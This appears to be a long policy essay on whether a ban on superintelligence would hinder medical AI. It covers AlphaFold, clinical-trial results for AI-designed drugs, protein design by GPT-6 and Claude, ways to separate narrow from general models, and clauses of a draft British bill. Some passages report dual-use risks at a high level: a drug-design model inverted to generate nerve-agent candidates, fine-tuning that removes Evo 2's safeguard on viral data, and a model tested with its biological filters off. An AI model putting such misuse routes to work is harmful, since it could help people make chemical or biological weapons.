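Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so knowing the protein's shape helps chemists design them. A doctoral student could once spend years finding the shapes of a handful of proteins by isolating them and photographing them with an electron microscope. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly every human protein. A structural biologist told Transformer's writer at the time that everything he had been working on might be "just … done".

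DeepMind had unusual advantages in building AlphaFold. Scientists had spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank with protein sequences and their structures, so the developers had a large, clean set of examples. They also knew exactly what they wanted the system to produce, and other scientists could check its predictions by experiment. Cancer researchers have no comparable database, and the treatment they are looking for might be a small molecule, a vaccine or a living cell. AlphaFold's success is therefore weak evidence that another narrow system could do the same for cancer. It is also weak evidence that a superintelligence could, because the same data would be missing.

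AlphaFold had a large and quick effect on research and earned its developers a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. Its effect on patients will take longer to appear, and nobody can yet count the lives saved by drugs that began with it. A drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from the choice of a target to approval, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods for designing drugs. A company that began a project when DeepMind released the human protein structures in 2021 would therefore expect approval between 2031 and 2036.

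AlphaFold will deserve only part of the credit for those drugs when they arrive. Knowing a protein's shape helps a chemist to block it, but does not show whether blocking it will make a patient better. Transformer argues that even perfect predictions of every protein structure would not bring researchers much closer to understanding why cancers spread. Campaigners can fairly cite AlphaFold as evidence that a narrow system can transform a field of science, but it does not yet show that narrow systems can supply most of the cures.

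### How drugs designed with AI have done in trials

Clinical trials are a more direct test. A Phase I trial gives a drug to 20 to 100 people, mainly to learn whether it is safe and at what dose. A Phase II trial uses up to several hundred patients to see whether the drug seems to work. A Phase III trial typically compares the drug with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000 patients. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

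In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues made the best-known count of compounds from AI-focused biotech companies that had entered trials. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they searched the pipelines of more than 100 such companies and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 that had finished Phase I, 21 succeeded, but only 4 of 10 succeeded in Phase II.

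A newer comparison comes from the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies succeeded in Phase I over the latest three years, which he calls a substantial advantage over similar programmes without AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II.

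The usual success rate of drugs in clinical trials depends on which drugs and years researchers count. *Redefining drug discovery*, a review of AI in cancer treatment, gives a historical range of 40% to 65% for Phase I, whereas the FDA says about 70% of drugs move on to Phase II. Estimates for Phase III differ more. The FDA gives 25% to 30%, but Teslo (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, gives an average of about 58%.

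| Trial phase | AI drugs, count published in 2024 | AI-enabled programmes at small firms, 2026 | Ordinary drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 75% | 40–65%, or about 70% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 (40%) | About the same as similar programmes | About 33–40% |
| Phase III | No useful record | Too few to analyse | 25–30%, or about 58% |

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, another review, offers a likely explanation for the pattern. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, including how the body absorbs and clears it, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that behave well in the body. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. AI has made no visible difference in Phase II so far.

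The Phase I advantage may be smaller than it looks. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* includes a criticism from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases and familiar chemistry, where unexpected problems are rarer. The Phase II results cover only ten drugs, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 17% and 69%.

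About 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase I now win approval. If the 88% Phase I success rate is real and success rates in later phases stay the same, that share would rise to between 10% and 17%, depending on the baseline Phase I rate. This would be a valuable gain for patients and investors, but more than four in five drugs would still fail.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda, is the drug closest to approval, and it fits this explanation. It completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for Sotyktu, an older pill. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA should decide on zasocitinib by mid-March 2027. Nimbus discovered the drug using both machine learning and physics-based simulations, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. Sotyktu acts on the same protein and has been on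 sale since 2022, so zasocitinib seems to be a better molecule for a target that doctors already knew to be useful.

Rentosertib is a harder test because Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the target and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a Phase IIa trial in China, 71 patients took part, the drug was well tolerated, and lung function improved more at higher doses. Insilico registered a Phase III trial with 320 patients in July 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). If that trial succeeds, it will be good evidence that AI can pick a new target that matters to patients. GB-0895, an antibody that Generate:Biomedicines engineered with AI, entered Phase III in December 2025.

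Other drugs have disappointed. Recursion's treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain proved safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of benefit, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Exscientia and Sumitomo discovered DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, unusually quickly. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that its developers dropped it after Phase I even though it appeared safe. Drugs discovered without AI often fail in these ways too, so the failures don't show that AI is useless, but they do show that a drug discovered quickly may not become a cure.

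### Shortening a ten-year path

Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing rentosertib's target to a refined molecule, work that usually takes four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. The drug entered Phase I in 2021, and five years later Insilico was only preparing for Phase III. AI saved about three years at the beginning, but the trials have already taken longer than that.

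Faster discovery has a limited effect. Suppose a drug takes ten years from the choice of target to approval, with four years for discovery and laboratory testing, five for trials and one for regulatory review.

| Scenario | Discovery | Trials | Review | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year | 10 years | – |
| Discovery takes half as long | 2 years | 5 years | 1 year | 8 years | 20% |
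| Discovery and trials both take half as long | 2 years | 2.5 years | 1 year | 5.5 years | 45% |
| Discovery takes half as long, trials take one year | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year | 4 years | 60% |

Even if AI made discovery instantaneous, the path would still take six years. Real trials take longer than the example assumes, so it overstates the share of time AI would save. The median time for clinical development was ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). If discovery takes four and a half years before that, halving it reduces the total by 16%, from 14.5 years to about 12.3.

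Clinical development has not been getting reliably shorter. It took 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, then rose to 10, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). IQVIA attributes the delays to slow enrolment, longer trials and gaps between trials. Some of that delay has nothing to do with biology, so better software might help companies find patients and plan their next trial sooner, and general AI agents might help more.

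Amodei suggested in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that better drugs could shorten trials to about one year. Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster, thinks he confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Amodei is right that a trial of a more effective drug needs fewer patients. As a rough rule, a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many, and a smaller trial takes less time to recruit. But researchers still have to wait for the outcome they want to measure.

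Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in older women. Researchers can test drugs for it on rats that lose bone much as these women do, and the results predict human responses unusually well. About 84% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis drugs succeed, compared with the 58% average she cites. If a shortage of promising drugs were the main problem, that success rate should attract investment, but only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent, so a Phase III trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years, and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

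A regulator can shorten such trials by accepting a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about. For osteoporosis, that could be bone density instead of fractures. The FDA uses surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. According to a 2015 study Teslo cites, blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment because companies could bring drugs to market faster. Yet the effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint took 12 years. Teslo argues that scientists had the skill to do it much sooner, but different companies held the data, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the official process was slow and obscure.

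She also recommends Australia's system for early trials, in which an ethics committee approves most studies and researchers only have to notify the regulator. People in the industry told her that trials there can start dosing patients about twice as fast as in the United States. A government could adopt that system under a ban on superintelligence, so some of the time Amodei hopes to save would not depend on more powerful AI.

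### More drugs, or better guesses

Amodei's forecast is mostly about how many discoveries scientists make each year, rather than the ten years it takes to develop one new drug. With many projects under way at once, new treatments could arrive much more often after the first few years, even if each one took as long as before.

Javorsky answers that companies cannot multiply the number of patients available for trials. If AI produces ten times as many drug candidates, companies must find ten times as many volunteers or leave most of the candidates untested. The alternative is to choose better candidates. At an approval rate of 7.9%, 100 drugs that enter trials yield about eight treatments. If AI could predict which drugs would work, the same number of trials could in principle yield up to 12 times as many treatments, a larger gain than any plausible saving in discovery time.

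ProMarket argues that investors should watch whether AI can learn to predict which drugs help patients, instead of the crowded business of designing molecules, because nobody knows whether it will. Better data and methods might make it possible, or the biology might set a limit that more computing cannot overcome. Phase II results so far show no sign of a breakthrough, but companies designed those drugs with older AI, so the results are weak evidence of what the systems of late 2026 can do and even weaker evidence of what superintelligence could do.

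Teslo expects progress to depend on data from people. Most AI systems in drug development learn from data on animals and on cells in dishes. Better predictions will require many more small, early human trials, which take time even when regulators allow them quickly. If she is right, a narrow model trained on good human data might perform nearly as well as a superintelligent one, because both would be limited by how quickly the same measurements could be collected. In the earlier formula for lives lost, *S* and *T* would then be close together, and relatively few lives would be lost because of the ban.

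If Amodei is right, *S* could be much larger. A superintelligent system might notice something scientists have missed in existing data, or invent a way to measure disease that makes long trials unnecessary. The long-overlooked uses of CRISPR are a fair precedent. Existing trials can't rule this out, because nobody has built such a system.

As of late 2026, the evidence supports only a modest version of the claim that limited AI tools could deliver the medical gains. These tools can speed up discovery and produce safer molecules, and they may soon produce an approved drug. So far they have not made treatments more likely to work or shortened drug development as a whole. Even Javorsky warns in her roadmap that promising AI projects in cancer will all fall short of their potential unless governments also fix the data, the trials and the way health systems pay for cures.

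## Whether medical AI can be separated from general-purpose AI

A law can exempt limited AI tools only if its drafters can define which systems are limited. AlphaFold is easy to classify because it clearly could not overpower a government. The distinction is harder to draw with general-purpose models, which now do some of the same kind of work and which scientists have begun using to run specialised programs for designing proteins.

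### Why AlphaFold is the favoured example

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Living things mostly use 20 kinds of amino acid, so a biologist can write the chain as a string of letters. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, takes that string and predicts where the atoms sit in the folded protein.

The program first searches databases for similar proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other, because a mismatch might stop the protein working. Positions that change together across many species are therefore likely to be neighbours. A neural network combines these clues with patterns from known structures, refines its estimate of which parts lie close together, and calculates the coordinates. It also scores its confidence in each part of the structure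 from 0 to 100, so a chemist knows how far to trust that part.

DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 structures that scientists had found by experiment, and then on the network's own most confident predictions for another 350,000 or so proteins. Training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Each core could do at most about 61.5 trillion operations a second, so the total was no more than:

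128 × 61.5 trillion × 950,400 seconds ≈ 7.5 × 10^21 operations

The pause in the American bill starts at 10^25 operations, more than 1,300 times as many.

The user gives AlphaFold a protein sequence, and the program runs a fixed calculation and then stops. It cannot plan, take actions such as sending commands to other software, or respond to a request for an Alzheimer's treatment. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules, but its output is still a set of atomic coordinates. A person has to choose the protein and decide what to do with the prediction.

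AlphaFold is a good example for campaigners because almost any test they might propose would distinguish it from general-purpose AI. For the same reason, it is little help in choosing between the tests.

### From a hospital scan to a laboratory agent

A hospital image classifier is even simpler than AlphaFold. It learns from scans that doctors have labelled, then estimates the probability that a new scan shows, say, a tumour. By 2025 American regulators had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading images.

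Large biological models are broader. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. A model that does this well gives a low probability to sequences that would not work in a living thing, so researchers can use it to spot harmful mutations. *The DNA Whisperers* (2026) reports that Evo 2 can also design genes and draft genomes as long as those of simple bacteria, without extra training for each task. Evo 2 is narrow in that it works only in biology, but it can do many kinds of task within that field.

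Evo 2 also needed far more computation than AlphaFold. It has 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and its developers trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each letter, or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations in total (6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion).

General-purpose models can use other programs as well as answer questions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can work directly in professional scientific software to inspect data and explore results. R&D World lists the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among the early users of Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers.

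| System | Input | Output | Training operations | Can it take actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital image classifier | A scan | Probability of disease | Perhaps 10^18 | No |
| AlphaFold 2 | An amino acid sequence | A protein structure | Under 10^22 | No |
| Evo 2 | A DNA sequence | Probabilities and new sequences | About 2 × 10^24 | No |
| GPT-6 with laboratory software | Text, images or data on almost any subject | Text, code and commands to other programs | Unpublished, probably above 10^25 | Yes |

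Some systems belong between the last two rows. OpenAI and the longevity company Retro Biosciences developed GPT-4b micro, a small GPT model specialised for proteins, and used it to redesign proteins that help turn adult cells back into stem cells. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* joins a protein model to Qwen3, a general language model, so that it can explain a protein's predicted function in words. *AMix-2* (2026), from researchers in Shanghai and Beijing, trains a single model on both text and protein sequences.

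Researchers build these hybrids because much of what people know about proteins is in written papers, and because biologists want to ask questions in ordinary language. But lawmakers who exempted "specialised" AI would have to decide whether a language model with extra training in biology counted as specialised.

### GPT-6 as a protein designer

OpenAI reported on 24 November 2026, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general models could do work previously done by specialised ones. The models used reasoning and code to design protein structures and sequences. In one case, the model proposed how a new protein and its target might interact, then wrote and ran code to look for shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction.

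The hardest laboratory test was to design small proteins that bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes for five targets, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. OpenAI's partner Onava, a protein company, made 322 of the designs and detected binding in 35, or 10.9%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) that RFdiffusion, a specialised program for designing protein shapes, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper. The comparison is rough because the two sets of targets only partly overlap.

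*OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, reports that 35 proteins designed with OpenAI's GPT-6 bound their intended targets. Each of the five targets had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 proteins bound IL-17A, which some psoriasis drugs block, and only one bound TrkA. A general model that does well on one target may therefore do poorly on another.

GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from proteins that already worked, which is easier than inventing new ones. It rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound their target. It also redesigned fragments of five antibodies used as treatments, and 179 of 272 (66%) could still bind.

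OpenAI also ran tests solely on computers. On MotifBench, which requires a new protein to contain a specified structural feature, 43.7% of designs from an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, the model the laboratory tested, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. When predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein, GPT-6.2 was correct about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialised DiffDock-L. OpenAI warned that the models might have memorised some of the benchmark answers.

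OpenAI still needed two specialised structure-prediction models, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, to screen the candidates, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026). The GPT-6 models were also weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for. Binding is an early step in developing a drug, and none of these proteins has yet been through the tests of specificity, stability and safety that a drug would need.

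Anthropic had taken a different approach a few months earlier. The company's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed binding proteins as well as leading human experts, or better. Claude found working binders for 14 of 15 targets, with hit rates of about 22% to 35%. Horsman's *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026) explains that Claude did this by running specialised programs that experts already use, including RFdiffusion3 and ProteinMPNN. Horsman thinks the real innovation is that someone who is not a protein designer can now direct such a project in plain language, although Anthropic's instructions to Claude ran to about 30,000 tokens (word fragments).

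Both results make it harder to separate medical AI from general-purpose AI. OpenAI's models took over part of a narrow program's job, while Claude operated the narrow programs, as a scientist would. Claude's approach produced higher hit rates, though on different targets. At least for now, protein design seems to go best when general and specialised models work together, so a ban that separated them would hinder that work to some extent.

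### The 950 agents and their enzyme

Protein design has a clear goal and a test for success. Anthropic's other result in biology was closer to the open-ended discovery that Amodei expects from powerful AI. Research on CRISPR began when scientists noticed an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic set up a group to see whether general models could make such discoveries systematically.

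On 23 September, Anthropic announced an early success, Claude's discovery of a new enzyme system. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic writes that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that about 950 agents searched a huge DNA database. Nobody knew what the enzymes did, so the discovery had no medical use yet, but Bassi called the work a major advance because the AI had done it mostly on its own.

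Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the agents had found an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. An expert at the University of Copenhagen questioned the claim that the AI had made the discovery independently. He said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times article *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

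The dispute bears directly on tool AI. The Copenhagen team seems to have used Claude as an assistant in its own research, and the expert says the team reached much the same result as Anthropic, which used Claude as a large group of agents with little supervision. If he is right, scientists did not need the agents to find this enzyme system, although the agents may have found it much faster. If the agents did work alone, the case for autonomous AI in biology is stronger. Either way, a law that distinguishes tools from agents would have to treat these two uses of Claude differently.

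### Four ways to draw the line

Campaigners, companies and governments have proposed several tests that could separate medical tools from dangerous AI. These tests give the same results for AlphaFold and the hospital classifier, but different results for general models.

| Rule | Image classifier | AlphaFold | Evo 2 | GPT-6 with laboratory software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system | Legal | Legal | Legal | Depends on supervision and skill |
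| No system that is both general and superhuman | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal until it beats everyone at most tasks |
| No training above 10^25 operations | Legal | Legal | Legal | Probably illegal |
| No advanced hacking ability | Legal | Legal | Legal | Illegal for GPT-6 Astra |

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre judges AI systems by their combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He worries least about systems with only one of these properties, such as a bidding bot, a small language model and the Go program AlphaGo. He considers systems with two more useful but says they need careful management, and he would forbid those with all three. GPT-6 is general and very capable at many tasks, so its status would depend mainly on how autonomous it is.

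Autonomy depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A biologist can ask GPT-6 one question, or can give it a goal, a budget and access to a laboratory. A developer can turn the first use into the second with ordinary software, without training the model further. A ban on building autonomous systems would therefore be hard to apply to the model, and regulators would have to enforce a ban on autonomous use in every laboratory that rents one.

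Aguirre partly anticipates this. He wants people to stay closely involved and make the important decisions. Where a system acts alone, he wants guaranteed limits on what it can do, with a numerical probability of failure and a justification for that number, as engineers provide for other dangerous machines. This is sensible, but nobody can yet give a convincing number for a large language model. His conditions could be read strictly enough to rule out Anthropic's enzyme search, or loosely enough to allow almost any system with a scientist present.

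Aguirre also proposes composite systems, in which several limited components work together under human oversight. Claude's protein project resembles one, because most of the programs Claude ran are narrow. But no component in Aguirre's version comes close to artificial general intelligence. Claude, the kind of component that worries him, made many of the choices a human designer would otherwise have made, so removing it would also remove most of the automation.

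In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale that rates AI systems separately on performance and breadth. Performance levels include "competent", at least as good as the median skilled adult, and "superhuman", better than all skilled adults. Breadth is either narrow or general. AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish are rated superhuman and narrow. A system that was both superhuman and general would be artificial superintelligence, and the researchers knew of none.

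Rating an AI's performance separately from its generality is the clearest way to explain why a superhuman medical tool need not be superintelligent. It also matches the campaigns' definition, which compares AI with all humans across many tasks. As a legal test, it would allow very capable general models, since a model could outperform 99% of specialists and still fall short of "superhuman". It also leaves open which tasks should count as general. GPT-6.2 is excellent at attaching small molecules to proteins but poor at predicting whole structures, so its rating even within biology would depend on the choice of tests. A regulator could apply those tests only after someone had trained the model, which is late for a ban on development.

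The DeepMind scale rates autonomy separately from capability, with levels that run from AI as a tool to AI as a fully independent agent. This allows for cases where people use a capable model in a limited way, but a legislator would still have to decide whether to restrict the model or only its use.

Thresholds of training computation avoid these judgements, because regulators and companies can calculate before training whether a model will exceed them. AlphaFold and the classifier are far below a threshold of 10^25 operations. Evo 2 used about a fifth of that amount, which is closer than many supporters of medical AI might expect. A successor using five times as much computation would fall under the pause even if it were trained only on DNA.

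Developers have reasons to build such a successor. While working on GPT-4b micro, OpenAI found that larger protein models trained on more data got predictably better at biological benchmarks, much as language models do. Training the protein model ESMC 6B took 2.37 × 10^23 operations, according to its Hugging Face page, at least 30 times AlphaFold's total. ESMFold2, which helped screen OpenAI's designs, is built on ESMC 6B. A legislator could exempt models trained only on biological data, but the hybrids that also learn from text would need another rule.

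A threshold can also miss dangerous systems. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually allows more capable models. The threshold also counts only training. Claude's protein project used 12,500 hours on H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second, for a total of up to 4.5 × 10^22 operations. That is about six times the most that AlphaFold's training could have needed, and the threshold would count none of it. Aguirre's proposal to cap the computing power used to run AI as well as to train it would partly solve this problem.

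Bans on particular capabilities target the danger most directly. A law could, for example, forbid AI that is expert at hacking but allow AI that excels at designing proteins. AlphaFold and Evo 2 would clearly be allowed. GPT-6 Astra would not, because OpenAI says that it meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, and it scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The same model also inspects data in scientific software, so a hospital that used it only for research would still be using a model with a forbidden skill.

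OpenAI could reply that customers do not get the full hacking ability, since it ran those tests without the safeguards it applies to the product. The legality of a medical product could therefore depend on whether the law required models to be tested with or without their safeguards. Testing with safeguards would keep more medical uses legal, but a thief who copied the model could remove the safeguards. Testing without them is safer, but it would bring many more general-purpose models under the ban, because programming skill helps with both analysing data and breaking into computers.

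### Dangerous tools that are not superintelligent

These rules all assume that narrow systems are the safe ones, but a program limited to biology or chemistry can still help someone kill a great many people. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, showed how easily an ordinary drug-design program could be misused this way. They normally used the program to avoid toxic molecules, a purpose similar to that of the toxicity models Javorsky praises. When they changed it to reward toxicity instead, it produced about 40,000 molecules in under six hours that it rated as potentially lethal, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of these molecules, and making a nerve agent is much harder than designing one.

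Biological models raise a similar worry about viruses. In a talk published as *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) discusses Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute trained without data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The model is very bad at generating viruses that infect people, but the institute released it openly. Nielsen thinks anyone with suitable data could quickly undo the safeguard by training the model further, and the Evo 2 paper also warns that further training may get round it.

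Medicine gives people a good reason to do that further training. Gene therapies often use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, so their designers need to understand how viruses infect people and escape the immune system. Nielsen argues that healing and harming draw on the same knowledge, and that a deeper understanding of biology will make people better able to do both. If he is right, any biological model that is excellent at designing viral therapies will also be of some use for designing dangerous viruses.

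His argument also applies to general-purpose models. He cites work by a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open general-purpose language model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a general OpenAI model with its biological filters switched off reproduced published biological AI tools and ran protein-design projects. General models may therefore be more dangerous than specialised ones, because they can give biological skill to people who lack it, but banning them would leave the specialised models in place.

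American policy has treated biological models more strictly than general ones. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Evo 2 and ESMC 6B would both have exceeded the lower threshold. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required only reports and would not have stopped anyone's research, but it shows that a government worried about catastrophe may want to watch some of the systems that campaigners promise to leave alone.

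Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous. He wants strong restrictions on the public release of powerful systems, comparable to those on details of nuclear weapons, because users can usually remove the safety measures. Evo 2's open release would be an obvious candidate. Many academic biologists depend on open models, which they can inspect and adapt without paying a company, so restricting a tool's release could make it much less useful to them even if it stayed legal. Campaigners can accurately tell scientists that the ban on superintelligence would not affect narrow AI, but some supporters of the ban also want restrictions that would.

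### Whether clear cases are enough

Campaigners can reply that a rule does not need a perfect boundary. Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Both can kill, but the chainsaw is a tool and the tiger is inherently unsafe, and people can tell them apart without classifying every object in between. Legislators often rely on this kind of judgement. For example, they forbid people to practise medicine without a licence. A surgeon and a neighbour giving advice about a cough both know whether they need one, although there is no exact point at which advice becomes medical practice.

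AlphaFold is very different from a system that could outthink every human. If almost all medical AI resembled AlphaFold, the campaigners' reply would be good enough. Unusual hybrids would raise mostly legal questions, because an unclear boundary does little harm when few valuable systems are close to it.

How much medicine would lose under a ban depends on what general models add to it. In protein design, the evidence from 2026 mostly favours the campaigners. OpenAI needed specialised models to finish its designs, and Claude got its best results by operating programs that human experts could operate themselves. If a ban removed general models, biologists could still design proteins with RFdiffusion and AlphaFold, but research would be slower and more expensive without the general models' help.

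The loss would be greater for a small laboratory without a protein designer, and it would grow if general models kept improving. GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 on a test of ranking mutations by their effect on stability, up from 0.41 for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's unreleased model has already outperformed RFdiffusion on one benchmark. SecureBio's tests suggest that general models can also help scientists write new specialised ones, so a ban on general models could delay the specialised tools that campaigners propose instead.

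The middle cases therefore matter, and a legislator can't settle them by pointing to AlphaFold. A legislature could ban the clear cases of superintelligence and require a licence for powerful general models, with officials deciding each application individually. A regulator could approve GPT-6 for a hospital's research, for example, on condition that the hospital kept it off the open internet and had staff check its decisions. This would apply the distinction between a model and its use better than any of the simpler rules, but it would take time and require officials with considerable technical skill.

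Under licensing, campaigners could still honestly promise a radiologist that her image classifier would remain legal, but they could not promise a Moderna researcher who relies on Claude that she could keep using it before the regulator had made its decision.

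## What the draft bans say about medicine and research

ControlAI's draft of the British bill contains no exemption for medicine or research. A hospital or laboratory would avoid the ban only if the bill's definitions did not cover its work, and the American bill seems to work the same way. A draft treaty by researchers at MIRI expressly protects medicine, although MIRI would prefer that nobody tried to build an advanced medical AI at all.

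### How far the British definitions reach

Clause 2 of ControlAI's draft defines an AI system very broadly, as any system that can adapt its behaviour to inputs in ways its developers did not fully specify. Most software that learns from examples would probably qualify, including a hospital's image classifier, although a lawyer could argue that a program that runs the same calculation every time does not adapt.

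Medicine's main protection is therefore clause 3, which limits the definition of superintelligence to systems that threaten national security because they can overpower or get around the state. A drug-design program that helped a terrorist make a nerve agent would not normally meet this test, because the damage, though serious, would come from the poison and the terrorist, not from any power the program had over the police.

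General-purpose models are closer to meeting the definition of superintelligence. A prosecutor could argue that enough skill at breaking into government computers meets it by itself. Sobel evidently doesn't think present models qualify. According to Pinsent Masons, he told the Commons that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" and described what would happen if somebody developed it in Britain.

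Clause 5 would require the home secretary to list four precursor skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into doing harm, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology. The last matters most to medicine because it covers designing or modifying anything that poses a substantial risk to public safety, including chemical and biological weapons.

A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", with no meaningful human direction of the important steps. A person who only supplies equipment or carries out the system's instructions doesn't count as directing it. Amodei's virtual biologist could easily be independent in this sense, because its human staff would be following its instructions. Most drug-design programs could not, because a chemist has to choose the target and decide what to do with the results. However, the test is what a system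 can do, so a model that could do the work alone would still count as independent if a laboratory supervised it closely.

Clause 14 makes automated AI research a crime. Clause 6 covers work aimed at enabling AI systems to design, train or test other AI systems without a person approving each important stage in advance. The draft does not limit this to powerful AI. Under the broad definition in clause 2, an agent that designed and trained a new tumour detector by itself would be doing AI research. This is realistic, since SecureBio found that a general model could already reproduce published biological AI tools. A laboratory could protect itself by having a scientist approve every stage. It could also argue at trial that using such an agent is different from working to make such agents possible, but the offence carries a life sentence.

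The draft would affect other developers mainly through clause 13. This clause requires the home secretary to prescribe precautions against accidentally improving a precursor skill. Developers would have to filter out training data that might contribute to such a skill and avoid rewarding the skill in training. They would also have to identify and manage other abilities that could carry over into a precursor skill.

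Many abilities that medicine needs could carry over in this way. A model that predicts whether a compound is toxic has to learn from data on toxic compounds. If its developer removed the most dangerous compounds from that data, the model would be worse at warning chemists about them. A British developer might also have to leave out data on some viruses, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2, even if gene therapy designers needed that data.

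The draft does limit what the home secretary can demand. Before making the rules, the home secretary must give Parliament evidence that they restrict nothing beyond what the threats require, and must review that evidence at least every six months. The burden on each developer must also be proportionate to the risk that the work will improve a precursor skill. A hospital that trains a classifier on X-rays should therefore have to do almost nothing to comply. But the value of the work doesn't affect the burden, so two equally risky models would face equal burdens even if one was for childhood leukaemia and the other wrote advertisements.

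Clause 29 comes slightly closer to protecting patients. It would let the home secretary order someone to stop using an AI system for up to six months at a time if one of the system's precursor skills approached a dangerous level, even if the user had broken no law. The home secretary would first have to consider how the order would affect that person's lawful activities and whether a milder measure would be enough. A hospital halfway through a drug trial could argue against an order on those grounds.

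### No defence for good intentions

Clause 7 contains the main offence, which a person can commit intentionally or recklessly. The intentional version covers activities designed to develop superintelligence or help develop it. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as helping.

Clause 7(3) removes the defences that a medical researcher would be most likely to offer against a charge of intentional wrongdoing. It is no defence that the work was meant to produce "benefits of any kind", that it was an adjunct to research for other purposes, or that it followed a voluntary safety code.

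Suppose a vaccine company trains an agent to design, without human help, flu viruses that could escape existing vaccines, so that the company can prepare new vaccines before such viruses appear. The company is deliberately making the agent better at altering dangerous viruses. If a court decided that this was a precursor skill, the company's good reason for doing so would be irrelevant to its guilt. A government laboratory doing the same work would have no special protection, because the ban also binds the Crown.

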